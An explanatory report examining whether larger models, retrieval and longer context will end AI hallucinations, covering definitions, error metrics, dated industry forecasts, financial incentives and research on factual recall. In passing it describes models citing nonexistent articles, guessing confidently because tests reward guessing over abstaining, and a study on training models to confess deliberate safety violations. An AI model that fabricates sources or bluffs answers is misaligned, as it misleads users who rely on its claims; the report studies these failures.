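# Whether scaling, retrieval and longer context will make AI systems grounded

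## What it means for an AI system to be grounded

A large language model is a computer program that produces text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Its sentences are equally fluent whether or not anything supports them. A claim is *grounded* if a source available to the system supports it, whether that source is a document someone supplied or the text the model learned from in training. A *hallucination* is a claim stated as fact that no such source supports. Many AI companies and their customers expect larger models, document search and longer inputs to eliminate hallucinations. Testing that expectation requires a clear definition of "grounded", and researchers have not agreed on one.

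### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the input (the question, any accompanying documents and the answer so far) and on the model's weights. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, which developers adjust during training to improve the model's predictions of the next token across a very large body of text. The same computation produces both well-supported and invented sentences, and no step in it checks a claim against a record.

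*Parametric knowledge* is the information stored in a model's weights during training. A model uses it when it names the capital of France with no document in its input. This knowledge stops at the date when the developers stopped collecting text, and there is no reliable record of which text each piece of it came from.

The *context window* is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. Instructions, documents and the earlier conversation must all fit inside it.

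*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's input before the model answers. It does not change the model's weights, so the answer can draw on the retrieved passages, on parametric knowledge, or on a mixture that the reader cannot easily separate.

### Support, truth, confidence and faithfulness

Two recent benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing models) use almost exactly the definition of hallucination above. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as hallucinated if neither the knowledge in the model's parameters nor the documents in its input support it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination the same way and argues at length for keeping it separate from factual correctness. Philosophers also use the term "symbol grounding"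 for a separate question, how words get their meaning at all.

An example from Bang and colleagues shows the difference between grounded and true. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, in 2021. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but the training text supports it, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination. They compare it with a request for information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. If a model praises the shop's collection of novels, its answer has no source of any kind.

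The two failures need different repairs. A newer document would correct the Olympics answer, but for the bookshop the right response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents hallucinations without adding knowledge, whereas retrieval adds knowledge.

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration describes a system's answers on average, and a system can be calibrated even when it is purely guessing, provided it assigns suitably low confidence to its guesses.

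Faithfulness is agreement with a particular document, which can conflict with a system's other sources. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. In this report's terms, the reply is grounded, because the training text supports it, but unfaithful to the passage.

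Liu and colleagues conclude that every such verdict depends on three choices, usually unstated: which body of facts counts as the reference, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For a summary, the document takes precedence. For a question without documents, the real world does, although the model can draw only on its parametric knowledge. In their RAG example, the retrieved passages override what the model learned in training, but a designer could decide otherwise.

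### Hard cases

Suppose a system correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and cites a journal article that does not exist. The training text amply supports the statement about boiling water. But the citation is also a claim that a certain article exists and reports this fact, and nothing supports that. Fan and colleagues assess every cited claim in two ways. *Reference grounding* is whether the cited source exists and the system has identified it correctly. *Content grounding* is whether the source supports the claim. If either fails, they count the claim as a hallucination, so the true statement about boiling water would count as one. This seems strict, but a reader could not use the citation to check the statement.

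A real source cited for something it does not say is harder to catch. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim describes SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is accurate in every detail, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time, and only someone who opens it will notice. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to check a little over 120 claims by hand for Fan and colleagues. Failures of this sort were also more common. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed on the reference in 7.0% of claims and on the content in 29.5%.

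A grounded answer can be false if the document is wrong. Bang and colleagues give a model a text which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and ask where they took place *according to the document*. The answer "on Mars" is false, but it is faithful and grounded. The answer "Paris" is true, but Bang and colleagues count it as a hallucination. The question was about the document, and nothing supports the claim that the document names Paris. If the user had asked only where the Games were held, any training text recent enough to cover them would have supported "Paris". Similarly, a company's retrieval system that uses an outdated manual can be perfectly grounded and still give staff wrong instructions.

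The final example is a lucky guess. A user asks what year a small-town bridge opened, and neither the training text nor the input mentions the bridge. The model answers "1931", which happens to be right. The claim is true but unsupported, so it is a hallucination under the definition used here, though no one could tell from the answer alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such behaviour to that of students who guess at hard exam questions, and argues that most tests encourage it by penalising admissions of uncertainty. The paper defines hallucinations more narrowly, as plausible but incorrect statements. That definition would exclude "1931" and include "1932", even though the model would be guessing in both cases.

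### Rival definitions

The word "hallucination" came from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Liu and colleagues recount that machine translation researchers borrowed it for output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on summarization then used it for any passage that the source text did not support, even if the passage was correct. Once people began asking models questions without giving them a source text, the meaning spread to false statements about the world. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 review across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the term.

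Confusion about the term "hallucination" has persisted despite complaints about it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

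Kim and colleagues would count only confident errors and sort them by rewording the question about ten times without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the knowledge was in the weights but the model failed to apply it, which they call a semantic illusion. If no version does and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Rewording can repair a semantic illusion, but a confabulation probably needs outside documents or further training.

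The choice of definition matters because the same sentence can count as a hallucination under one definition and not under another. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be accurate but is not in the reference text. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of nine tasks, counts such additions as hallucinations wherever the task supplies a text, even if they are correct. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) does not count a correct claim as a hallucination if it appears anywhere in the training data, even if it is missing from the article under evaluation. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the hallucination rate is the share of cases in which a model answered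 when it should have abstained. One of its tests consists of 100 questions without supporting documents, all of which call for abstention, so even a correct answer raises the rate on that test.

Outsiders also rarely have access to the full training text of a commercial model, so they cannot check directly whether it supports a claim. Bang and colleagues instead write questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that developers train on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned something different from another source, in which case a conflict with Wikipedia proves little. They ask for citations and check those, which tests whether support exists and can be found, but only indirectly tests what the weights contain. Short-answer tests mostly just compare answers with an answer key, so the Tokyo answer counts as an error and the lucky 1931 counts as knowledge.

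### Counting errors

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%, and 10% of all its responses are wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a different denominator in its benchmark of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the *hallucination rate* as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which here is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The *net score* is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, here 50, on a scale from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues called it the Omniscience Index, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the newer name.

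In full, with *c* for correct, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A partially correct answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the answer key has 24.8. Such answers slightly lower the hallucination rate because they add to its denominator.

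Bang and colleagues define "hallucination rate" differently, as the share of attempted questions that a system answered wrongly. In the invented example that is 10 out of 70, or about 14%. The table compares the measures for this example and two real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the real models' right, wrong and declined answers on SimpleQA, and the remaining rows are calculated from those figures.

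| Measure | Invented example | System that always declines | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 30% | 100% | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 0% | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 10% | 0% | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 14% | undefined | 54% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 25% | 0% | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | 50 | 0 | −4 | −51 |

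The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy but far worse on every other measure of quality in the table, because it almost never declined to answer.

The choice of denominator can also create a large difference between models that otherwise look alike. On Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o was wrong in 45% of the answers it attempted and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 48%. But GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and the Llama model 83%. With the AA-Omniscience formula, the same results give hallucination rates of about 91% for GPT-4o and 9% for the Llama model. The lower rate does not make the Llama model more useful, since it answered fewer than one question in ten correctly.

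A system that declines all 100 questions in a test gives no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is a perfect 0%. Something close to this can happen on a real leaderboard. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 1%, but was not among the top three on either accuracy or the index. The net score partly corrects for this, since declining everything earns only 0. But a score of 0 would still have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, because most of them gave more wrong answers than right ones. They consider declining everything rare in practice, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

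For longer answers, the rate of unsupported content also depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. If an answer makes ten claims and one lacks support, the rate is 10% by claims and 100% by answers. Fan and colleagues count claims in law, research and medicine and whole answers in programming, so the average they report for each model mixes the two measures.

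## The argument that unreliability is temporary

The *engineering argument* is the claim that ungrounded output is a temporary defect, which scaling, retrieval and longer context will remove. *Scaling* means raising model size, training data and computation, including the computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. People who make the argument usually give only its conclusion, often with a date. Written out in full, it has four premises:

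1. Ungrounded answers come from missing knowledge or missing ability.
2. Scaling, retrieval and longer context supply what is missing.
3. Improvement continues predictably as spending rises.
4. The remaining error soon becomes small enough for people to rely on the output.

A model that has never read about a small-town bridge might guess that it opened in 1931. A larger training set might include a local newspaper that gives the date. A search might find the town's website, and a long enough context window could hold the whole municipal archive. In each case the model gets the missing fact and no longer has to guess.

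The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. If a model guesses because its training rewarded guessing, more knowledge will make it guess less often, but it will still guess when it doesn't know the answer. And even if the error rate falls as predicted, it may be too high for hospital use.

### The argument at its strongest

A careful defender of this argument needs AI errors only to become about as rare as the human errors people already live with. *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (Nielsen, 2025) cites a 2005 study of American newspapers that found factual mistakes in 61% of 3,287 stories, and a 2014 meta-analysis that estimated that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of adult primary care patients in the United States. People cope by asking for second opinions and double-checking the most important cases. Nielsen, a usability expert, argues that an AI system should be compared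 with the person available to do the job, not the best person in the world.

The remedies may also work better together than alone. Suppose a model lacks the knowledge to answer 20% of the questions a company's staff ask, and a search finds the missing fact for nine out of ten of those. If the model reads the documents correctly, only 2% of the questions remain. A larger model would shrink the original 20%, and a longer context window would help where the search returned the wrong page.

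Experience gives the argument some support. Nielsen points to technology start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, where each new model release turned many projects from "not working" to "working". Anyone who had judged those projects by the models available at the time would have cancelled them too early.

Defenders also compare AI with earlier technologies. In TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT*, a column from spring 2025, Lance Ulanoff recalls growing up with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. He thinks AI is improving even faster, and agrees with a friend who expects it to eventually make no mistakes. The friend, who uses AI to compare insurance policies, assumed for the time being that one fact in ten would be wrong.

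This comparison is weaker than it seems because Moore's Law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, not a fall in errors. Computer hardware and passenger aircraft did become very reliable, largely because engineers could trace a failure to a faulty part or procedure and change it. Developers can rarely do that with a hallucination because no reliable record links a model's answer to the text it learned from. The history of technology is a reason to expect improvement, but it is not enough to predict how fast that improvement will be or when it will come.

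### Forecasts with dates

Several prominent people have supplied dates of their own.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI | June 2023 | Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" | End of 2025 at the latest | Missed, except on summaries |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2023 | A "much, much better place", and no longer a topic | June 2025 at the latest | Half right |
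| Raza Habib, Humanloop | April 2024 | Solved "within a year" | April 2025 | Missed |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2024 | Answers that people can largely trust are "several years away" | No date | Open |
| Jakob Nielsen, usability expert | February 2025 | An insignificant issue in most domains | 2027 | Not yet due |

Suleyman made his forecast in a post on X, which Crovitz quotes in *AI gets accurate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied "Bet?", and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, said he had already offered Suleyman $25,000 and received no reply. According to Marcus, the only source Crovitz cites for this, Suleyman would count hallucinations as "largely eliminated" even if a model still went wrong 20% of the time.

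Even with such a generous threshold, the result depends on the task. In spring 2025 TechRadar reported rates below 2% for some leading models on the leaderboard of the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which checks whether a model's summary is supported by the source document. On SimpleQA, however, o4-mini was wrong on 75% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%. In Fan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on content grounding in nearly 30% of research claims, even with web search. These are hard tests, and everyday error rates are probably lower, but Suleyman did not exclude hard questions from his forecast.

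Altman was answering Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, at an event in New Delhi. He expected the improvement to take "a year and a half, two years", after which "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). The low rates on summaries partly support his prediction of improvement, but people were still talking about hallucinations when the two years ran out. In June 2025, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that high-profile errors kept embarrassing users and that AI makers were prioritizing speed and scale over limiting such errors. In September, OpenAI published an article that described hallucination as a problem it had not solved. Storchan's *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* presents the article in French with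 a commentary. Later that month, a corrected version of a report for the Australian government replaced the original because some citations and references contained errors. Willison (2025) lists the case under hallucination and AI misuse.

Habib, a former Google AI research intern who co-founded Humanloop, had a different reason for optimism. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, reports his view that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers fine-tune them on human preferences, and that the fine-tuning undoes this. Habib therefore saw the task as preserving that calibration. The year he predicted ended in April 2025, five months before OpenAI's article. But his missed deadline is weak evidence about scaling, because he did not think missing knowledge was the main problem. He said "the knowledge is kind of there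 already". If he is right, the engineering argument's diagnosis is at least partly wrong.

Nielsen's forecast is the only one based on a calculation. He took hallucination rates from the HHEM leaderboard, which then covered 102 models, and found release dates for 72 of them. A straight line through those points falls by 3 percentage points a year and reaches zero in February 2027. He also found sizes for 62 models. A line fitted to those falls by 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and reaches zero at about 10 trillion parameters, a size he expected models to reach around 2027.

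The agreement between the two dates is weak evidence because both lines use the same leaderboard and many of the same models. Nielsen also assumes that models grow a hundredfold every two years, or tenfold a year, so 3 points per tenfold increase and 3 points per year are the same rate. His explanation that bigger models know more fits the data poorly. In a summarisation test the necessary facts are already in the document, so a lower error rate mainly shows that models follow a text more closely. A straight line of this kind also can't hold for long, since it would soon predict error rates below zero. Only results from later models can show how far the decline continued.

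Nielsen warns that a regression line is not a true predictor, particularly with data this scattered. He forecasts that errors will hardly matter in most domains by 2027, but he does not expect them to vanish, because "the last edge cases are always harder to solve than we think".

Huang's public position changed quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* covers an interview at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which ITC.ua (2024) reported in November. Huang said people still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated, and that in the meantime "we have to keep increasing our computation". Less than fifteen months later he told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating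 himself*. The Decoder acknowledges that he may have meant errors had become rare. Taken literally, the statement was false, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show.

Marcus also describes a much bolder forecast from 2023. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Generative AI's Most Prominent Skeptic Doubles Down*, he says that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet any sum that hallucinations would disappear within three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. This is only Marcus's recollection of the conversation, so it would be unfair to judge Hoffman by it.

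Companies that sell retrieval or source data have been more cautious. Vectara, a retrieval company, runs the HHEM leaderboard. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, its representative Awadallah calls detection the first step towards fixing hallucinations. He describes a possible future system in which an automated editor corrects errors before the user sees them, but gives no date for it. Crovitz, whose company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sources, predicted that 2024 would be the year models "begin to stop" making things up, which is too vague to grade.

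### What would count as success

Hardly any of these forecasters defined success. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had to work out a definition themselves. In the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, the creator was willing to accept a reputable report that hallucinations had fallen by 95% or more. He would judge the whole product, including any web search and knowledge bases, rather than the bare language model. He also said the answer might be no if he could produce a hallucination by copying someone else's prompt. That test is far stricter, since a system could improve by 95% and still fail on one well-chosen question.

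One trader instead proposed a SimpleQA test that requires a model to get fewer than about 3% of answers wrong and attempt more than half of the questions. The second condition stops a model from passing by declining almost every question. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would fail both conditions, with 26% wrong and 48% attempted, but those figures are for the model without web search, which the market allows.

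Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, did not expect a quick solution. *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8% in November 2025, and the market for 2028 stood at 40% in February 2026. Another market asked which remedy would solve the problem for most applications by 2028. In May 2025 traders gave 53% to "It won't be", 15% to internet and database access, and 9% to bigger models with more data and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Play-money prices are weak evidence about the future, but they show that people who followed the subject closely did not consider a solution certain.

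### Who gains from the argument

When Huang told CNBC that AI no longer hallucinated, he was defending his customers' spending against concerns that it was excessive, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026). Those customers, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, could spend $660 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on Nvidia's chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026). Nvidia's shares rose by more than 7.5% that day, Asianet Newsable reported, but Huang had talked about much more than hallucinations, including very strong demand for AI.

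How much AI is worth depends partly on whether its errors are temporary. If a lawyer must check every AI-drafted contract, the software saves only part of the lawyer's time. The Decoder points out that a real solution would make most human checking unnecessary, so legal advice could be fully automated and code could go straight into use. An investor who expects that outcome can justify a much higher valuation than one who expects the checking to continue indefinitely. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimates that around half a trillion dollars has been invested in the premise behind pure scaling.

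Buyers have their own reasons to believe the gap will close. Nielsen advises companies to "wait and be happy". A complex business application can take two years to build, so a company can start now on a project that today's error rates would rule out, and expect better models by the time it launches. This is sensible if the models improve enough, but otherwise the company will have built something it cannot safely use, and the model's developer will still have collected its fees.

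These incentives also encourage real improvement. Crovitz argues that AI companies depend on selling licences to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information, which gives the companies a strong reason to fix the problem. Some uses put much less pressure on developers. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers new ideas. Habib thought AI could be useful without a solution, since people already cope with search engines that return links instead of an answer.

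Critics and people offering fixes also have products and reputations at stake. NewsGuard licenses its source ratings to Microsoft for the Copilot chatbot, so Crovitz's company earns money from the view that models need better sources. Vectara sells retrieval and also runs the leaderboard that both Nielsen and TechRadar used. Marcus founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought, and he promotes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Demand for all of these alternatives would be lower if scaling alone solved the problem. Figures from either side therefore deserve an independent check, though these interests don't make the claims false.

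### "This isn't fixable"

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave O'Brien the opposing view in 2023. She describes a language model as a system that models how likely different strings of words are, given its training text. That is useful in a spell checker or a transcription service, where a person or a recording has already supplied the content and the model only smooths the wording. A chatbot also has to supply the content, which it does by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word. Bender concludes that language models "only ever make things up", and that when the result is correct, "that is by chance".

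She overstates the case if "by chance" means at random. Models name the capital of France correctly almost every time because the training text contains far more true statements about it than false ones. But her argument doesn't depend on that phrase. A model is accurate to the extent that likely text is also true. For an obscure fact, the likely text may be false, because the training data contains too little about the fact to make the right answer the likely one.

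Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 series fit this prediction. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, Storchan gives 51% for GPT-5, 39% for GPT-5.2 and 45% for GPT-5.4. But the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 41.8% for GPT-5 to 57.7% for GPT-5.2. Storchan attributes the lack of improvement in factual recall to OpenAI's reliance on web search, which makes memorised facts less important.

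That explanation also shows where Bender's argument is weakest. The argument concerns a model that writes from its weights alone, whereas a current product can look up the bridge and quote the page. Looking things up can make the true sentence the likely one, although it does not make the model check its own sentences. Computer scientists have since offered proofs that some hallucination is inevitable, but Bender's case rests instead on the "mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, gave O'Brien much the same account of the mechanism. She said models predict the next word, so "there will be some rate" at which they get it wrong. The remaining dispute was over how low that rate could go and whether it would be low enough.

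Bender also warned that as models improve, their remaining failures will probably be on obscure points, where readers are least likely to notice them. A lower error rate does not automatically make a system safer to rely on. Someone who finds an error in every tenth answer keeps checking, but may stop after a hundred correct answers and miss the next mistake.

### Missed dates and falling rates

A dated forecast combines the engineering argument with a guess about speed, and a missed date proves only that the guess was wrong. Suleyman could still have been right about the remedies. But repeated misses are a good reason to distrust the next date, and a forecaster who keeps moving the deadline without naming a result that would change their mind is no longer making a testable claim.

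It is just as easy to mistake a falling error rate for a gain in knowledge. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, a useful improvement, but it did so by declining more questions, not by getting more right. Under the engineering argument, the remedies should supply missing knowledge, but on this test they did not.

Error rates can also fall towards a floor above zero. Suppose five generations of a model have error rates of 18%, 10%, 6%, 4% and 3%. Each new generation halves the distance to 2%, so further progress of this kind would never take the rate below 2%. Someone who saw only the first three rates might reasonably expect the errors to disappear, because early data often cannot distinguish such a curve from one that falls to zero.

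Storchan notes that people now give AI systems longer and more complex tasks, which contain more factual claims than anyone can check one by one. As answers get longer, they can become more likely to contain an error even if the model makes fewer errors per claim. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate falls to 1% but the answer grows to a hundred claims, the chance rises to about 63%.

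Testing the argument therefore requires more than a drop in a single metric. The most useful experiments change one remedy at a time, keep the questions fixed, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

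## Larger models and more reasoning

Developers often increase model size and reasoning together. A larger model can hold more facts, while more reasoning can only help the model make better use of the facts it already has.

### How much a model can store

Training on a sentence saying that a bridge opened in 1931 shifts a model's weights slightly, making "1931" a little more probable after the bridge's name. Adjustments for the rest of the training text can easily undo that shift, so a fact usually has to appear many times before a model learns it. A larger model has more weights in which to record facts.

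Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a language model can store. They invented people with random birth dates, home towns, universities and employers, wrote short biographies of them, and trained models from scratch only on these biographies. Because the details were random, the models could not infer them from general patterns, so Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how many bits each model had stored. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or weight, when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

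Web text is much less tidy than these biographies. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text, much as a web domain name would, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much storage one rare fact needs. If the bridge could have opened in any of 500 years, specifying the year takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512.

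| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters for one date | Parameters for a billion dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 billion |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 9 | 9 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 180 | 180 billion |

The estimate leaves out the space needed to record which bridge each date belongs to, and it assumes that results from small models and invented biographies carry over to commercial models. Even so, the largest model in the table is far smaller than the largest open models, which have over a trillion parameters, so storage space is probably not the main obstacle. The table doesn't cover facts that appear very rarely, such as the date of a small-town bridge that might be on three web pages, far short of 100 exposures.

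### Facts that few documents mention

A *long-tail fact* is one that appears rarely in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested how much this rarity affects a model's accuracy. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is a rough measure, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained relevant information.

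People who were given the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference in accuracy.

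They then looked at questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Across the BLOOM family, each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM. This figure is very uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, the gain from each tenfold increase varied between models and datasets, and human accuracy was measured on people who could read the relevant text.

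More training data would not easily solve the problem either. Five times as much web text might raise the number of pages about the bridge from three to fifteen. Judging by BLOOM's results, that would help only a little. Different collections also tend to cover the same facts. When Kandpal and colleagues compared five, questions with many relevant documents in one collection usually had many in the others too.

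### Newer results on size

These findings are from 2022 and 2024, and the models studied are now old. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026; not the Li of the 2024 paper) reports that later work has raised the capacity estimate to about 3.6 bits per parameter. That would cut the lowest figures in the table by almost half.

Bojie Li's test has 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from common knowledge to details such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. He gave it to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

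Release date made almost no difference to factual recall. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by about 0.13 points per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have caught up with older large ones very quickly. If factual recall had improved at that pace, scores would have risen by about 15 points a year. Better training methods seem to have made small models more capable without adding much to their factual knowledge.

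Li's test builds in some of this relationship between size and recall. He sorted the questions with six reference models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one missed. But filtering with six models probably can't explain a trend across 93.

The gains also varied widely by tier. A tenfold increase added between 22 and 30 points on the middle tiers, about 8 on the sixth and only 2 on the seventh. Li describes accuracy on each tier as an S-shaped curve that barely rises until models reach a certain size, then climbs quickly and levels off. If he is right, the extrapolation to 10¹⁸ parameters may be far too pessimistic, because a straight line through the flat start of such a curve misses the steep part. On the sixth tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter open model, scored 17% without reasoning.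 OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.5, so the gap may have causes other than size. Even the best models scored only 22% to 28% on the seventh tier, partly through lucky guesses.

Developers can give a model more room for facts without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each answer, which supports the engineering argument. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters take part in producing each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model stored almost as many facts as an ordinary one of the same total size, even though it used less than 9% of its parameters at a time.

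In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of earlier research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has improved average performance but that models still fail on rare and specialised knowledge.

### Knowing more and knowing what one knows

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with equal confidence and gets 40 wrong. One upgrade teaches it the answers to ten of those 40, which leaves 30 errors. Another upgrade adds no facts but makes the model decline 30 of the 40, which leaves 10 errors. The model with the first upgrade knows more, but the model with the second leaves users far fewer errors to find because it is much better at recognising what it doesn't know.

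Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most progress on factual questions has been like that in the first upgrade. Their argument covers models without search or other tools, and they use "hallucination" to mean a confident error. They point to results on SimpleQA Verified, where most leading models decline few questions, so they give a wrong answer to nearly every question they don't get right. The models with low error rates decline much more often, including on questions they would have answered correctly. No model in the comparison combines high accuracy with very few errors.

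Yona and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess their own failures. The training worked for deliberate safety violations but did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error if nothing inside it distinguishes that error from a correct answer. Published measurements of how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones also fall short of what they think is necessary.

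The evidence measures how well models perform, but not what caused their gains. Showing that most of the gains came from extra knowledge would require following successive models over time and separating that effect from improvements in declining questions they would get wrong. The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that the second kind of progress also happens. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions. If it had known exactly as much as o4-mini and declined at random, its accuracy would have been about 12%, but it scored 22%, almost the same as o4-mini. The most likely explanation is that it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

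Tests that report only accuracy don't show such gains. Bojie Li's main score counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, and on that score Claude Opus 4.6 got 73.5% while Opus 4.8 got 61.9%. Li thinks the later models mostly became more cautious, not less knowledgeable. They may therefore be safer to use despite their lower accuracy.

### Why reasoning can help or harm

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. If asked when the bridge opened, it might write down 1931 and 1938, note that the king who opened it died in 1936, and rule out the later date. This check is useful, but it relies on the same weights as the original guess, so more steps only produce more guesses if those weights contain nothing about the bridge.

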